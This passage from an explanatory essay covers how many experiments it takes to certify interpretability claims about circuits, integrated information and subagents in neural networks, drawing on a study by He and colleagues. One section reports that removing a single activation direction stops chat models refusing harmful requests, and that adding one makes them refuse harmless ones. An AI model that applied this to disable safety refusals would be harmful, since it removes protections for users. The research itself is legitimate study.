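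All of these results concern the worst case. If a question is intractable, every fast method fails on some networks, but those may look nothing like the networks that training produces. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true is also intractable, yet programs for solving this problem work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several of their questions about single inputs translate into this problem, so researchers could use those programs to answer them.

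They also accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far "speaks against this". Existing methods often find circuits that disagree with one another or don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These results are only weak evidence about how hard the search is, because the methods could be crude or the network could have many good circuits.

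### The price of one claim

Researchers often want to establish just one claim, for example that three particular heads are enough to make a model choose the right name. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many experiments this takes. It defines a certificate as a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it under this rule must be at most α, whatever the network is like.

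The price depends on a quantity they call the information distance, D. Consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and how much evidence an average trial gives against each of them. D is the amount of evidence against the one that is hardest to rule out, assuming that the researchers choose the best mix of experiments. If D is zero, the experiments can't separate the network from mechanisms that falsify the claim, and no number of trials can certify it. If D is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs

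average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so the minimum is about 300 trials if D is 0.01 and about 30,000 if D is 0.0001. He and colleagues prove that researchers who know nothing about the mechanism beforehand can get close to this minimum when α is very small.

Suppose that three heads succeed in 95% of trials, and the claim is that they succeed in more than 90%. The closest false alternative is that they succeed in exactly 90%, so

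D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

and the certificate needs at least 180 trials on average. If the heads really succeed in only 91% of trials, D is about 0.0006 and the minimum is more than 5,000. The price grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold.

He and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which differ from one another only in the random numbers used in training. In one of the five, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the median certificate took 391 interventions. In another, the best pair succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the median certificate took about 73,000.

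Researchers usually just estimate each circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and check whether any circuit passes the threshold. With many candidates, one may pass by luck. When He and colleagues tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point, it accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### Equal behaviour, different integration

Some claims have a D of zero if researchers can observe only behaviour. He and colleagues give an example with two networks of four unreliable units:

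- In the recurrent network, each unit checks whether an odd number of the other three are on. The units get this right between 78% and 85% of the time.
- In the feed-forward network, the units form a chain. The first is random, and each of the others copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time.

The input is the state of the first unit, and the output is the state of one unit two steps later. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever state the other units started in. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, while the chain, like any feed-forward network, has none.

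Setting this input and reading this output can't show that the recurrent network is integrated, however many trials are run. Recording one unit partway through gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The two networks match only at this delay, but for any recurrent network and any delay, one can build a matching feed-forward network by giving each time step its own layer of units. So input-output tests at a single delay can't reveal the integration that Albantakis thinks a system needs to have goals of its own.

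Recording only part of a network can also leave D at zero. In one experiment, He and colleagues recorded three of the recurrent network's four units after a single step. The results were compatible with no integrated information and with as much as 1.13 bits, depending on how reliable the unrecorded unit was. Repeating this experiment would never narrow that down, but recording the same three units one step later can.

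### Claims near an edge

Certifying a claim can take many experiments even when the claim seems to be true by a wide margin. To measure integrated information, one finds the cut that does the least damage per connection severed, then reports that cut's total damage. A small change in the network can change which cut is selected, and the reported number can then jump. In a family of networks described by He and colleagues, it is above 0.87 bits on one side of such a jump and below 0.28 on the other. On the higher side, the claim that a network has more than half a bit is therefore true by a wide margin, however close the network is to the jump. But the number of experiments needed to certify the claim roughly quadruples each time the distance to the jump halves.

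The size of a circuit can also change when performance shifts only slightly, because it is the size of the smallest set of components that passes a threshold. In one of the models built like GPT-2 small, the best pair of heads succeeded between 93.7% and 96.3% of the time over the second half of training. The number of heads needed for a 95% success rate therefore went from two to three and back, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 99%.

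If we counted a network's agents by finding the smallest division that passes some test, there would also be boundaries where the count changes. For a network near one of these boundaries, telling whether it counts as one agent or two could take an enormous number of trials, even though the two descriptions sound very different.

### Circuits in trained networks

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were always right. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carried this information, using interchange interventions and a threshold of 90%. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

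GPT-2 small also differed from the five models like it, needing three heads where the others needed two, although all six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. For each model, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which took 33.6 million interventions per model. They also tested every pair among all 144 heads.

In each of the other five, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passed the threshold. So a narrow question, such as which two heads can switch the model's answer through their output at the last token, can have a single answer. The searches with looser rules found many circuits in GPT-2.

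He and colleagues then moved to models for which they had no such table of results. They tested seven openly available chat models, with between 0.36 and 7.6 billion parameters, on choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they ran a search that proposed small sets of heads. Before the final trials, they wrote down their claims and how many trials they expected each claim to need. In each trial, they took a new pair of prompts, copied the outputs of the chosen heads from the first prompt to the second, and checked whether the model then rated the first prompt's answer as more likely than the second's.

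They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each, and the number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of these. Even 200,000 trials weren't enough to settle the other three, which were all claims of more than 98% success in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded between 98.0% and 98.1% of the time. Any one certificate may be wrong up to 5% of the time, but all the certified sets also passed their thresholds on separate prompts, five of them narrowly.

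Some of these claims were that a good set exists among as many as 10^26 candidates. To certify such a claim, researchers need only one set that works. They count only evidence gathered after the search proposes that set, so a lucky result during the search can't count in its favour. The search and pilot tests together took about 8 million interventions, compared with about 335,000 for the 220 certificates.

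Showing that no smaller set would do takes many more trials, because researchers have to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took between 672 and 2,560 trials, while ruling out all the pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000. In a model with 576 heads, each pair took about two trials. That model has nearly 32 million sets of three heads, so at the same rate, ruling them out would take more than 60 million trials.

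In six of the 16 combinations, the researchers could certify both that a set was large enough and that no smaller set was. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 needs exactly two heads to recall capitals, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each need exactly three, although all three are almost always right.

In these six cases, a simple search found a circuit of the smallest possible size, which is some evidence that trained networks can be easier to search than the worst case. But the circuits contained only two or three heads, in models with 336 to 576 heads. A search over individual neurons would be far larger.

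He and colleagues also tested a claim about safety training. Earlier work had suggested that chat models' refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in their activations. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, the researchers certified that removing some direction stops refusals for more than 90% of them. This took between 120 and 200 trials per model. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of the requests. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. All 30 claims about refusal in these models passed.

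A reply counted as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near its beginning, so the trials tested whether the model used such phrases, not whether its answer was harmful. The certificates also show that one direction is enough to switch refusals off, but not that it is the only direction that would work.

### What "two agents" would have to mean

None of these certified claims was about a goal. To test the claim that a network contains two agents in the same way, researchers would first have to turn it into a claim about success rates. In the maze network, they might propose one set of components as a subagent that seeks cheese and another as a subagent that seeks the corner. They could then test four conditions:

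- With the cheese set disabled, the mouse still reaches the corner in more than 90% of mazes, including mazes where something blocks its usual route.
- With the cheese set disabled, it reaches the cheese in fewer than 10% of mazes.
- With the corner set disabled, it still reaches the cheese in more than 90% of mazes, again including blocked ones.
- With the corner set disabled, it reaches the corner in fewer than 10% of mazes.

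If the true rates are 95% and 5%, each condition needs at least about 180 trials. In the tests on chat models, certificates typically took about three times the minimum, so a couple of thousand trials might be enough for all four conditions. Researchers could assert the whole claim once they had certified every condition. The risk of error would still be at most 5%, because a false claim would have at least one false condition, which would rarely be certified.

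So the huge number of possible divisions makes an exhaustive search hopeless, but it doesn't prevent researchers from testing a particular division that someone has proposed. They would have to settle several other things beforehand:

- **What counts as a part.** If any translation between activations and subagents is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that almost any network fits the description. Certifying the claim would then be easy but worthless.
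- **Which mazes to use.** The certificate covers only the kinds of mazes that the researchers sample from. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead applies formal verification to circuits, which can guarantee a property throughout a whole region.
- **What counts as an agent.** A representationalist would add a condition about the internal states that represent the cheese and the corner. Anyone who thinks that a subagent needs its own means of navigation would require a test of that too.

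The researchers also need access to the network's internals. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model can't disable any of its parts, so D might be zero for them however many prompts they send.

Even with full access, showing that a network contains only one agent would be much harder than showing that it contains at least two. Researchers can show there are at least two by finding one division that passes the test, but to show there is only one they have to rule out every division, and there are about 10^43 ways to split 144 heads into just two groups. They could show something narrower, such as that no two subagents of one or two heads each pass the test, but larger subagents would remain possible.
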